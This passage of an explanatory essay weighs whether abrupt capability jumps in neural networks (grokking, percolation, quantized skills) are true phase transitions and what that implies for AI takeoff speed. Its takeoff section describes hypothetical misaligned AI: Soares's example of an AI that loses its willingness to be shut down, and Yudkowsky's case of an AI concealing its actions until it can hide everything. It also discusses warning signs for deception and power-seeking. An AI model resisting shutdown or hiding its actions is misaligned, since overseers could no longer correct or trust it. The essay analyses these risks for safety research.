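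To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns, which record the tokens each head attends to, from the checkpoint just after a jump. They inserted the patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before it and changed nothing else. This produced most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do the rest of the task and mainly failed to attend to the right tokens. Because the two checkpoints are close together, the experiment does not show that the model had been able to do the rest for long. The team also chose the heads that had the largest effect on the example being tested.

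Different examples of the same task jumped at different times, even within one run. Average performance over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than performance on any single example. Baherwani and colleagues cite a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that the smooth fall of the overall loss is the sum of many small jumps. That would reconcile smooth scaling laws with sudden learning. However, the Pythia experiments covered only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

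### A jump in time is not a transition point

All these experiments track a model over training time, with the data and settings fixed at the start. To locate a phase transition, a physicist varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and records the state the system settles into at each value. Measuring how long a droplet held below 0 °C takes to freeze would not reveal its freezing point.

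Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the modular addition experiment as a physicist would. Their control parameter was the share of the addition table used for training, and their measure of system size was the modulus. They trained 50 networks at each of ten shares for each of 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251. To get an order parameter, they found the five directions in which a network's internal activity varies most and divided the variation along them by the variation along all the others. The logarithm of this ratio is high when a few patterns dominate, as they do in a network that has found the trigonometric algorithm. Bi and colleagues averaged it over the end of each run, so it does not measure when the jump happened.

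As the modulus grew, the change from low to high values became steeper. To look for a fixed threshold, Bi and colleagues used a standard tool from physics, the Binder cumulant:

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²)

Here *m* is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 seeds. *U* is 2/3 if every seed gives the same value and falls as the results spread out. At a true transition point, the relative spread should be the same for every size, so the curves for different sizes should cross there. They crossed near a share of 0.39. In a second experiment, with finer steps and moduli up to 397, they crossed near 0.418.

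Bi and colleagues then tested whether the change was a crossover. Near a phase transition, the variation between seeds should peak, and the peak should keep growing with size, whereas in a crossover it should level off. A formula with unlimited growth fitted the second experiment far better than one that levels off, with a relative likelihood of about 4,400 to 1. They could not determine the type of transition. The results for the two largest moduli showed hints of a first-order transition, like freezing, but a first-order transition should have left some of the 50 networks in each phase, and the results formed a single group.

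This is much stronger evidence than a steep curve at one size, but it is not conclusive. The largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues tried only one formula for levelling off. Their two estimates of the threshold differ by more than the spread of the crossings in the second experiment, so the threshold may still be moving.

The time limit is a bigger worry, because each run stopped after at most 40,000 steps. If delays grow as they did in Power and colleagues' permutation experiments, five percentage points less data would make the wait five to eight times as long. Some networks below the apparent threshold may therefore have just needed more time. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked addition modulo 113 with only 30 per cent of the pairs, so the threshold does not depend on the task alone.

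"Size" in this test also means the size of the problem. Bi and colleagues kept the network the same throughout, so their result is not direct evidence about whether larger networks change more sharply than smaller ones.

Grokking looks something like delayed freezing if we treat the share of data used for training as the temperature. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent they generalised after a delay, and with 60 per cent or more they did so at once. Water likewise never freezes above 0 °C, can take a long time to freeze just below it and freezes quickly far below it. But during the delay, a supercooled droplet makes no lasting progress until a viable crystal forms by chance, while in a network that is about to grok, the algorithm grows the whole time.

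Physicists have not agreed on what kind of phase transition grokking is, if it is one. Some describe it as first-order, and others compare it to the slow relaxation of glass. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, used a simulated cascade to measure how far large training adjustments spread through networks of different sizes. The size of the largest cascade scaled as the number of parameters raised to a power, and that power rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it. But Wang's main experiment used a logical function with only four possible inputs and trained and tested the networks on the same four, so it cannot distinguish memorising from generalising, though Wang reports the same pattern for modular addition in a companion study.

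### A percolation model of learning

Training time can be a real control parameter if each step adds something new to the system. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) builds an example of this around a definition of emergence with three conditions. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve together, and the improvement must coincide with the model learning some general structure in its data. The first condition is weak, since many smooth curves are nonlinear. The third requires evidence of internal reorganisation, which a jump in scores does not provide.

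Researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes, in which, for instance, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and writing sentences from given words. It did not start to generalise about which descriptions fit which entities until later.

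Lubana and colleagues explain this last stage by percolation. In their account, entities and properties are nodes, and a sentence that combines an entity with a property links the two. If the training data includes sentences about men walking, lawyers walking and men being tall, the model can follow the links and infer that a lawyer can be tall. This works only within a connected cluster. With *E* entities and *K* properties, a giant cluster appears at about √(*EK*) links. For one class in the experiment, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

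As training continues, the transformer sees more sentences, which add more links, so training time can serve as the control parameter. The model predicts that quadrupling the number of properties will double the training needed before the sudden improvement. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point at which the transformer began to generalise about descriptions moved as predicted.

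The prediction failed for unscrambling descriptive sentences. The training needed to reach the turning point grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When the number of entities doubled, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent. Their formula predicts how the turning point moves, but not the step at which it occurs, and they did not test whether the change gets sharper as the language grows.

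Experiments with a toy language can show that hidden structure in the data can cause sudden learning, and that someone who knows the structure can predict part of the timing. Lubana and colleagues knew the structure because they designed the language. For ordinary text, researchers would first have to identify which structure a given ability depends on. The team left that to future work and suggested starting with Pythia's checkpoints.

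## Does a sudden gain in one skill imply a sudden takeoff?

Takeoff is the change from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The jumps researchers have examined closely are much smaller, such as a network learning modular addition or a language model starting to copy repeated text. For such jumps to produce a sudden takeoff, many skills would have to improve together, and those gains would have to lead quickly to faster AI research or more power over the world.

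### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such a change in 2022 and called it a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that masters fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It would not need training in its most dangerous skills, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He expects that, at the same point, its alignment (its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended) will fail to carry over to the new fields.

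Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread an animal's genes, and it gave humans hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about spreading their genes, they did not adopt that as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that many kinds of training push an AI toward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, because those work almost everywhere, but that nothing comparable pushes its goals toward what its developers want. In his example, a fictional company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The AI keeps its problem-solving ability in the real world but not its willingness to be shut down.

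This asymmetry does not depend on a phase transition. An AI whose abilities spread to new fields over ten years could still have goals that nobody intended. The asymmetry also does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable. Soares calls recursive self-improvement one possible route to a sharp left turn, and points out that humans outstripped other animals without it.

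The hypothesis has three essential claims:

- An AI's abilities extend to many fields without specific training.
- Alignment methods that used to work then fail.
- People do not stop this, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a fix.

The danger is greater if abilities in different fields extend at the same time, and if they do so in a discrete phase transition, but the hypothesis requires neither. Evidence against a phase transition therefore does not refute most of the hypothesis, though it weakens the claim that people could not respond, since a gradual change gives them more time.

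The hypothesis is hard to test in advance. Soares expects AI systems to improve on alignment tests before the turn, so he does not count good results as evidence against the hypothesis. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn could change his mind, but he does not specify the thresholds.

### The comparison with a nuclear pile

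Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, has long compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction in the pile would grow if *k*, the average number of atoms split by the neutrons from one splitting atom, was above 1, the same threshold as in Huberman and Hogg's tree of processes. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006 in December 1942. The reaction doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when Fermi stopped it after 28 minutes. If *k* had been 0.9994, one fission would have led to about 1,700 in total before the chain died out.

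The comparison shows that a tiny change can decide whether growth stops or continues, but not that the growth will be fast. With *k* at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The pile doubled in two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If one round of AI improvement took a month, the same *k* would give a doubling time of 96 years. At a *k* of 1.5, it would be less than two months. A fast takeoff therefore requires either short rounds of improvement or a *k* well above 1.

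A small further change can make growth much faster. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, published online to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that raising *k* by another 0.65 per cent would have made the pile explode. Until that point, the reaction depends partly on neutrons released after a delay, but beyond it the neutrons released immediately are enough to sustain the reaction, so each generation becomes far shorter. The closest equivalent in AI research might be removing the last step that waits for a human. Fermi had calculated the threshold beforehand, and the *Tale* argues that AI developers are nowhere near being able to do the same.

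Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice. The analogy is also inexact because the arrangement of uranium in a pile sets *k* while the neutrons multiply, whereas in self-improving AI, the ability that grows also affects how much each further improvement yields. That could raise *k* if smarter systems find improvements more easily, or lower it if the easy improvements run out.

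People also confuse the nuclear reactor, or "pile", with the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the best explosive was less than twice as powerful as TNT in 1940 and 4,500 times as powerful in 1945. She attributes most of that jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, and sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

### The gradualist case

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in 2021. By "slow", Christiano meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years still requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed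 the world.

Yudkowsky replied that a nearly finished technology need not have nearly the same effect as the finished one. There was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only about an hour before. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact. Even if an ability improves smoothly, an AI may start using it suddenly. For example, he argued, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it is certain it can hide everything before it acts.

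Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most over what evolution shows. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected for usefulness. Traits that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, but developers work constantly on making AI useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Fairly few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, and a human brain selected for making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear plant. So there are designs that generalise this far, whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right about that, but it does not follow that AI developers will reach such a design in a single step, and evolution is only one example.

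Christiano also asked why an AI that contributed little to AI research would suddenly start improving itself at enormous speed. If AI systems get steadily better at AI research, they should overtake human researchers when they are about as fast as humans, not when they are a million times faster. AI's impact would then take perhaps a year to double, not weeks.

A smooth input can cause a change that starts abruptly but takes a long time to finish. When a kettle heats water at a constant rate, the water starts turning to steam at 100 °C and stays at that temperature as it boils. At the same power, boiling all the water away takes more than five times as long as heating it from 0 to 100 °C.

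A simple model of AI progress behaves differently. Suppose human researchers add a fixed amount *h* to AI quality *q* each year, and AI adds *r* times its current quality:

d*q*/d*t* = *h* + *rq*

Quality rises almost linearly at first and exponentially later. AI contributes as much as the humans do when *q* = *h*/*r*, and progress is then twice as fast as with humans alone, whatever the value of *r*. The change is a crossover because it has no jump or critical point.

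A takeoff could still be very fast without a phase transition in any skill. Christiano suggested that AI might double the speed of research, double it again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the speed would grow without limit within a year. Bottlenecks would interfere long before that, but change could still be very rapid. Christiano also allowed for a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds, which would resemble the sudden freezing of a supercooled droplet.

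### Adding up a thousand skills

Whether jumps in single skills add up to a jump in overall ability depends on how the skills' thresholds are spaced. Suppose 1,000 skills each appear abruptly once training computation passes some threshold, and the thresholds are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across a millionfold range. Each tenfold increase in computation then adds about 167 skills, or one for roughly every 1.4 per cent increase. A plot of the total looks smooth even though each skill arrives in a jump.

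Now suppose that 500 of the skills also need one shared prerequisite. Skills that are otherwise ready have to wait for it, and they all appear at once when it arrives. The size of the jump depends on how late that is:

| Computation at which the prerequisite arrives | Skills just before | Skills that appear at once | Skills just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the starting amount | 83 | 83 | 167 |
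| 1,000 times | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 100,000 times | 417 | 417 | 833 |

A prerequisite gained early unlocks little, because few other skills are ready, while one gained late doubles the total. If the prerequisite improves gradually and different skills need different amounts of it, the total again rises gradually. A large jump in overall ability therefore requires a prerequisite that many skills share and that is gained late and abruptly.

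Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed the version without a shared prerequisite into a theory of scaling laws in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the *k*th quantum is useful in a share of cases proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), then once a network has learned *n* quanta, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to *n* to the power −α. A network ten times larger can hold ten times as many quanta, but the extra ones are useful so rarely that the loss falls slowly, as in the scaling laws.

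They tested this on an artificial task with 500 parts. In each part, a network had to work out whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. Some parts came up much more often than others. The network learned each part suddenly and at a different time, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens in this larger group each depend on several quanta. They also acknowledge that their riskiest assumption may be that everything a model learns is discrete, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one training run per size.

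The assumption that matters most for takeoff is that the quanta are independent. Michaud and colleagues write that a hierarchy, where some quanta depend on others, might make more sense. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) explores a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next, and finds that it matches published scaling laws better in one respect. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that simpler tasks are learned before the tasks that combine them. So prerequisites probably exist, but a chain of them makes skills arrive one after another. Many skills would arrive together only if the same skill was the last missing prerequisite for all of them.

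### Is there a shared prerequisite for general ability?

Human evolution is the main evidence that one skill can unlock many others. Induction heads are a much smaller example from AI, since they improve many kinds of text prediction. However, they form early in training, when a model has few other skills for them to unlock, and models that have them can still be weak at most things.

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but this is not enough to show that one skill depends on another. Larger models with more training improve at almost everything, so scores would rise together either way.

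The arrival of reasoning models is a better test. These models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, write out long chains of working before they answer, which could plausibly help with a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. The slope of the index changed, whereas if reasoning had made many latent skills available at once, the index should have jumped and then returned to its old slope.

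Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* sped up, but the fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Several other things changed during the same months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and the data can't separate their effects. An index built from many tests could also hide a real jump in some of them. Still, the best recent candidate for a shared prerequisite produced faster progress on many tasks rather than a sudden jump on all of them.

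### Warning signs

If abilities improve smoothly even when test scores jump, researchers might be able to predict dangerous ones. One proposal is to write examples of deceptive or power-seeking answers and measure the probability that successive models give them. A rising probability would be a warning even if no model had yet behaved that way.

We can't predict from a smooth curve where the jump will come, because nobody knows how many steps successful deception takes or how reliable each must be. The curves also rise smoothly for many tasks that never show a jump, so a rising curve may not even indicate which abilities will appear suddenly. The more modest version of the proposal uses only the direction of the trend to judge whether a behaviour is likely to appear at some point.

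A rising curve can also mislead, because a model may give a deceptive answer a higher probability simply because it has become better at writing coherent text. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose gradually and separated only above about 10²² training operations. A flat curve doesn't guarantee safety either. On a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies, PaLM models of every size scored about 50 per cent with ordinary prompts, but with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, scores rose with model size to nearly 100 per cent.

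Researchers can also look inside the network for the mechanism as it forms, as they have done for modular addition. This could give earlier warning, but they have to know what to look for, and deception may involve many circuits instead of one. If it does, it might be easier to anticipate, because the combined effect of many circuits tends to grow more smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text, since their model implies that more useful skills are learned first. This would help forecast when a skill will appear, provided that someone can define it precisely enough to count its uses and that it doesn't depend on learning another skill first.

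Developers can also choose a warning level in advance and act when a model reaches it, but agreeing on whether a model has reached it is harder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

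### A jump or a change of slope

A jump in capability puts a developer ahead of the trend by a fixed amount, whereas a faster rate of progress keeps adding to the lead. A developer moving at double the old speed gains an extra year's worth of progress every year. Progress in 2026 includes an example of each.

The clearest jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model can exploit a software flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often build an exploit that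 allowed it to run arbitrary code, which earlier models could rarely do.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms. Gaining a prerequisite shared by security skills in general should have improved both abilities, so this looks more like a jump in one skill.

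It also isn't evidence of a phase transition. Epoch AI compared finished models from different developers, and nobody varied one condition to look for a threshold. An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and two versions are too few to show whether the later gain was abrupt. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Even so, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a straight line on a graph does not rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

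METR's evidence concerns a change in the rate of improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of well-specified tasks (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,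 so outsiders can't check much of this.

Taken at face value, these numbers imply that AI made research about 1.6 times as productive. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. This is not far short of the doubling Christiano expected AI to bring, although he meant the whole field and METR studied one company.

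But the same figure is compatible with a pile that never goes critical. If each improvement leads to another 0.4 improvements on average (*k* = 0.4), every advance that humans make produces about 1.7 in total, and the process settles at that higher speed. With *k* above 1, it would keep accelerating. We can't distinguish the two cases from one estimate of the speed-up, but we could from repeated estimates, which would show whether the speed-up keeps growing.
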